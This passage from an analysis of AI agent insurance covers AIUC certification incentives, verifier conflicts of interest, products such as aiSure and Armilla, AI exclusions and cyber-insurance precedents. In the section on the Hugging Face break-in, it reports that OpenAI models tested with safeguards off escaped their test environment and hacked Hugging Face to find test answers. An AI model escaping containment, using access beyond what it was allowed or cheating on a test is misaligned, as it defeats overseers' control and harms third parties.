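The founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. But according to Why You Should Join, AIUC's partner insurers carry the policies and AIUC earns a commission, which makes the reply less convincing than it would be if AIUC paid the claims.

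Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer collects $1 million in premiums on certified agents and pays AIUC a commission of 15 percent. Claims then come to $3 million. Before its other expenses, the insurer has lost

$3 million + $150,000 − $1 million = $2.15 million.

AIUC has earned $150,000, though it could lose the insurer's business. If it had to pay 10 percent of all claims, it would owe $300,000, for a net loss of $150,000. AIUC does not appear to have said publicly whether it pays any share of claims. Unless it pays one, the founders are mostly arguing that their insurers will be strict with them.

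Even that argument applies only to insured agents, and nothing suggests that certified companies have to buy insurance. If a certified agent without a policy causes damage, no insurer loses money and AIUC risks only its reputation. It therefore matters how many certified companies also have AIUC-backed policies, but AIUC does not seem to publish that number.

### Should insurers choose the verifiers?

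The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a broader argument about private verification in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He criticizes proposals for governments to license private organizations to certify AI developers. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Connecticut has already passed a law that allows a pilot with up to five such organizations. Weil does not discuss AIUC's certificates, but the problem he describes is similar.

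He expects developers who can choose their verifier to pick a lenient one, and verifiers to become more lenient to win their business. Governments could take away the licences of the worst offenders, but to do that well they would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers, and the reason for using private verifiers was that governments lacked that expertise.

Weil, like Trout, would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays the resulting claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a competitor. Governments would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay, without having to judge which models are safe. He accepts that this would not work for the most extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that couldn't pay for one would have no more at stake than an auditor. For those, he wants direct public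 oversight, and he wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

Weil's account of Underwriters Laboratories is partly reassuring for AIUC. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which looks like the same conflict of interest, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works. The people who buy electrical goods are usually the ones a faulty product would hurt, so they want honest tests, which gives manufacturers a reason to pay for them. AIUC's present business is similar, since an airline that buys a bad chatbot has to pay for the false refunds. But outsiders would bear much of the harm from the most advanced models, as Trout also points out. AIUC's conflict of interest would therefore matter more if it began certifying the developers of those models, as its founders hope to do.

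Weil also mentions that insurers could hire independent firms to do the testing. AIUC could work this way if its partner insurers chose the auditors and paid for the tests. AIUC would then answer to the companies that lose money when it is wrong. Vendors would still bear the cost through their premiums, but they could no longer choose their own auditor. However, AIUC would probably have to stop selling certificates to companies that do not want insurance.

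## What insurers sell and whether it changes behaviour

In February 2026, the voice-agent company ElevenLabs became the first to buy a policy that relies on an AIUC-1 certificate. According to TBPN Digest, the policy covers false statements that cause financial loss, data leaks and unauthorized advice. AIUC's customers insure against the three to five risks that worry them most. A company usually knows its own weak points better than an insurer does, so it may mainly insure against the failures it expects. AIUC reduces this problem if it tests those risks thoroughly.

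Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs holds the policy, which applies to agents its customers deploy. If a clinic used one of these agents to answer the phone and it gave a patient bad advice, the patient would probably sue the clinic, which would want ElevenLabs to pay. ElevenLabs' announcement does not make clear whether the clinic could claim on the policy directly or would need its own certificate and cover.

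The announcement also leaves out the premium, limit, exclusions and insurers' names. AIUC said at its launch that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. ElevenLabs may have bought much less coverage than that.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the specialist firm Armilla began selling AI liability cover in April 2025. TBPN Digest is therefore wrong to call this policy the world's first AI insurance policy in its headline.

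### Errors and lawsuits

Munich Re's product, aiSure, works quite differently from ordinary liability insurance. An AI provider guarantees its customers a certain level of accuracy, and the policy pays if the system falls short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider guarantees its software will read 98 percent of invoices correctly and promises $5 for each error beyond that. If the software reads only 96 percent of a customer's million invoices correctly, the provider owes

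1,000,000 × 2% × $5 = $100,000.

The insurer can cover this without anyone suing or proving negligence. The insurance firm Mosaic sells such cover with Munich Re, for up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the threshold depends on the model and on what the provider has guaranteed. Munich Re says aiSure can also cover legal liabilities and the client's own losses. A related Munich Re product, *aiSelf*, is for companies that use AI they have built or bought.

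A guarantee like this would not have helped Air Canada, because one false promise hardly changes a chatbot's overall accuracy. It does give the provider a strong reason to measure errors, but a provider that guarantees very little may never have to pay.

Several other products come through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers take on unusual risks. The table compares four of the main products, using details from the providers, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

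| Cover | Buyer | Trigger | Limit | Check before cover | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC, for ElevenLabs | Maker of voice agents | Losses from false statements, data leaks or unauthorized advice | Undisclosed | AIUC-1 certificate | Undisclosed |
| aiSure, through Mosaic | AI providers | Performance below an agreed level | 15 million euros or dollars | Review of the model and guarantee | Mosaic, with Munich Re |
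| Armilla | Businesses that build or use AI | Poor performance, false statements or regulatory violations | $25 million | Not specified | Chaucer and Axis Capital |
| Testudo | Medium and large companies using generative AI | A legal claim made during the policy period | Not specified | Not specified | Lloyd's insurers |

Some products are much narrower. The cyber insurer Coalition pays for help responding to deepfakes. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own models, which excludes the many businesses that just use ChatGPT.

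Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with a list of 55 threats, such as data leaks and hidden instructions. They found that AIUC claims to cover 44 of the threats, more than any other provider, and that aiSure claims to cover 12. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials named it or used a phrase broad enough to include it, such as "AI agent failure". They call their totals an upper bound because the contracts may cover less.

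### Silent cover and new exclusions

Most companies that use AI have no insurance written for it and would have to rely on older policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI losses by name. AIUC led the paper, whose 37 authors include Kvist and Dattani but not Wang. Other authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and the research centre GovAI.

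Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* presents the 90 percent figure as the study's own finding, but it comes from a fact sheet by the insurance broker Aon, which employs three of the study's authors. The figure can only be a rough estimate, because Trout and colleagues also say that many insurers probably don't know their exposure and haven't asked their customers about it. Some people in the industry think the warnings are overblown and meant to sell new insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

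Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity, often by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of requests. Insurers with approval do not have to use the exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

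W.R. Berkley's exclusion is especially broad because it applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a passenger sued an airline over a baggage fee and wrongly claimed that AI had set it, the airline could lose its cover for the lawsuit.

CSIS also cites a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations, or about 80 percent, as excluded. That share overstates the gap, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a particular loss. For example, employment policies still cover discrimination by AI hiring tools, so a company has little need for its patent policy to cover it too.

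Insurers say AI losses are hard to price, and CSIS illustrates this with losses ranging from C$812 in the Air Canada case to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS wrongly attributes both to AI confidently producing false content, which is not what a copyright settlement is about. An insurer could price the two risks separately.

The risk of many claims at once is a better reason for caution. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a fault in one model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses shared by many companies in this way.

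Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including its false statements. This would exclude much of what businesses want AI insurance to cover. If an agent misquotes a refund policy, the model may have made up the terms, or the agent's maker may have set the agent up badly. Trout and colleagues admit that without good records it is often impossible to tell which happened. It would be useful to know whether the ElevenLabs policy has this exclusion, because false statements are one of the main risks it is meant to cover.

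The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS concedes that recent products give this view some support.

### Insurers and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. According to CSIS, they did not touch customer data.

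Verisk's planned exclusions for AI agents were not a response to this incident, although CSIS treats new exclusions as the insurance market's response to such incidents. Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the standard wording, confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting them, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eleven days before OpenAI admitted its role. Verisk may still have been worried about agents in general.

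The break-in did draw attention to a problem with older policies. Coverage under some of them depends on how they define a "user", and a policy that defines it as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent that acts on its own. CSIS mentions no insurance payment for the break-in. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help the wider community defend itself, but OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS published its analysis.

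### What the two reports recommend

Trout and colleagues think AI policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They call today's products expensive and often narrow. They want insurers to share data on incidents, agree on definitions, test agents repeatedly and base prices partly on the results. They also want regulators to set a date for ending silent cover.

CSIS likewise wants a shared incident database, run by the federal standards agency NIST. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously, while the law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. State regulators would set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI, much as Lloyd's did for cyber risks from 2020. CSIS also wants the government to prepare a backstop for catastrophes.

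Anaesthesia offers some precedent for expecting shared data to improve safety. American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers began pooling claims to find out what was going wrong, and used the results to recommend safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted these practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though insurers can't take all the credit because better monitoring equipment arrived in the same period.

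CSIS's last recommendation is that governments license independent organizations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the analysis and employs one of Trout's co-authors. Weil objects that developers would choose lenient verifiers. CSIS responds that Connecticut's new law and a bill in Ohio ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. This would prevent one conflict of interest, but developers would still choose and pay their verifiers.

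### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar incidents, is the closest modern test of whether insurers make their customers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurers mostly failed to do so. As CSIS summarizes their research, insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, required little security and did not consistently enforce those requirements. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

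Kvist, Dattani and their co-authors give a counterexample, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They count it among the minimum protections that cyber insurers came to agree on. This supports Trout's point that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections.

But the same authors think insurers acted too late. They argue that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pushed for minimum requirements earlier, multi-factor authentication might have spread sooner and reduced the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021. When insurers compete hard for customers, one that demands better security can lose business to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues cite *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, on this pressure. The attacks also gave companies a reason to improve their logins, so it is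 hard to tell how much of the change insurers caused.

Trout and colleagues also point to loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. The best quarter of large American cyber insurers consistently had ratios more than 20 percent lower than the market's, and 29 percent lower on average over eight years. In 2020 the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened to 74 points, from 53 the year before. They take this as a sign that some insurers are better at choosing customers and preventing losses.

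This is weak evidence that the customers became safer. The best quarter is by definition the insurers with the lowest loss ratios, so it would beat the market even if the differences were pure luck. An insurer can also lower its ratio by raising prices. If it collects $80 million and pays $40 million in claims, its ratio is 50 percent. If it then charges $100 million for the same cover and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 40 percent even though the insurer has prevented no attacks.

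Trout and colleagues report more encouraging results from a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose about 70 percent over four years among insured companies, compared with 250 percent across the economy. Insurers may have helped their customers, but they may also have turned away careless companies, or careful companies may have been more likely to buy insurance.

The average cyber insurance policy also covers only 28 percent of an insured business's losses from a breach. This is bad for the victims but, like a large retention, it reduces moral hazard.

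### What buyers think, and what nobody has measured

AIUC's potential customers had mixed reactions to its launch. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reports that among AIUC's early supporters and other AI founders, some were optimistic, while others feared a "new racket" that start-ups would have to pay for. That fear is understandable, since a small company may need the certificate to win a large customer even if getting certified does little to make its agent safer.

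Larger companies say they want AI insurance. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. More than 90 percent saw a need for cover against generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. But people often don't buy things they said they would pay for, and the respondents had not yet seen a particular policy's price or exclusions.

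ElevenLabs uses the insurance partly to reassure customers. It says that agents built on its platform can be up to 75 percent of the way to certification, and that one customer got its certificate in four weeks. ElevenLabs says the process made that customer's agent more secure, which is some evidence that certification changes behaviour, but it does not say how often the agent failed before and after.

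No published figures show that certified agents pay lower premiums or suffer fewer losses than similar agents without a certificate. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe an agent is, but AIUC does not seem to have published a price list or an example of a discount. Cyber insurers, by comparison, offer up to 25 percent off for excellent security. Kvist told TBPN that he expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects the data to price risks more precisely.

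Insurers may need a while to learn from claims whether certification reduces losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of uncertified agents cause a serious claim each year and certification halves the rate. With 100 uncertified and 100 certified agents, an insurer would expect two claims and one claim respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, it would expect 20 and 10, which would be more persuasive if the agents did similar work. But Trout and colleagues expect data on AI incidents to go out of date within months, so many of the agents may have changed by the time an insurer has enough claims to compare.
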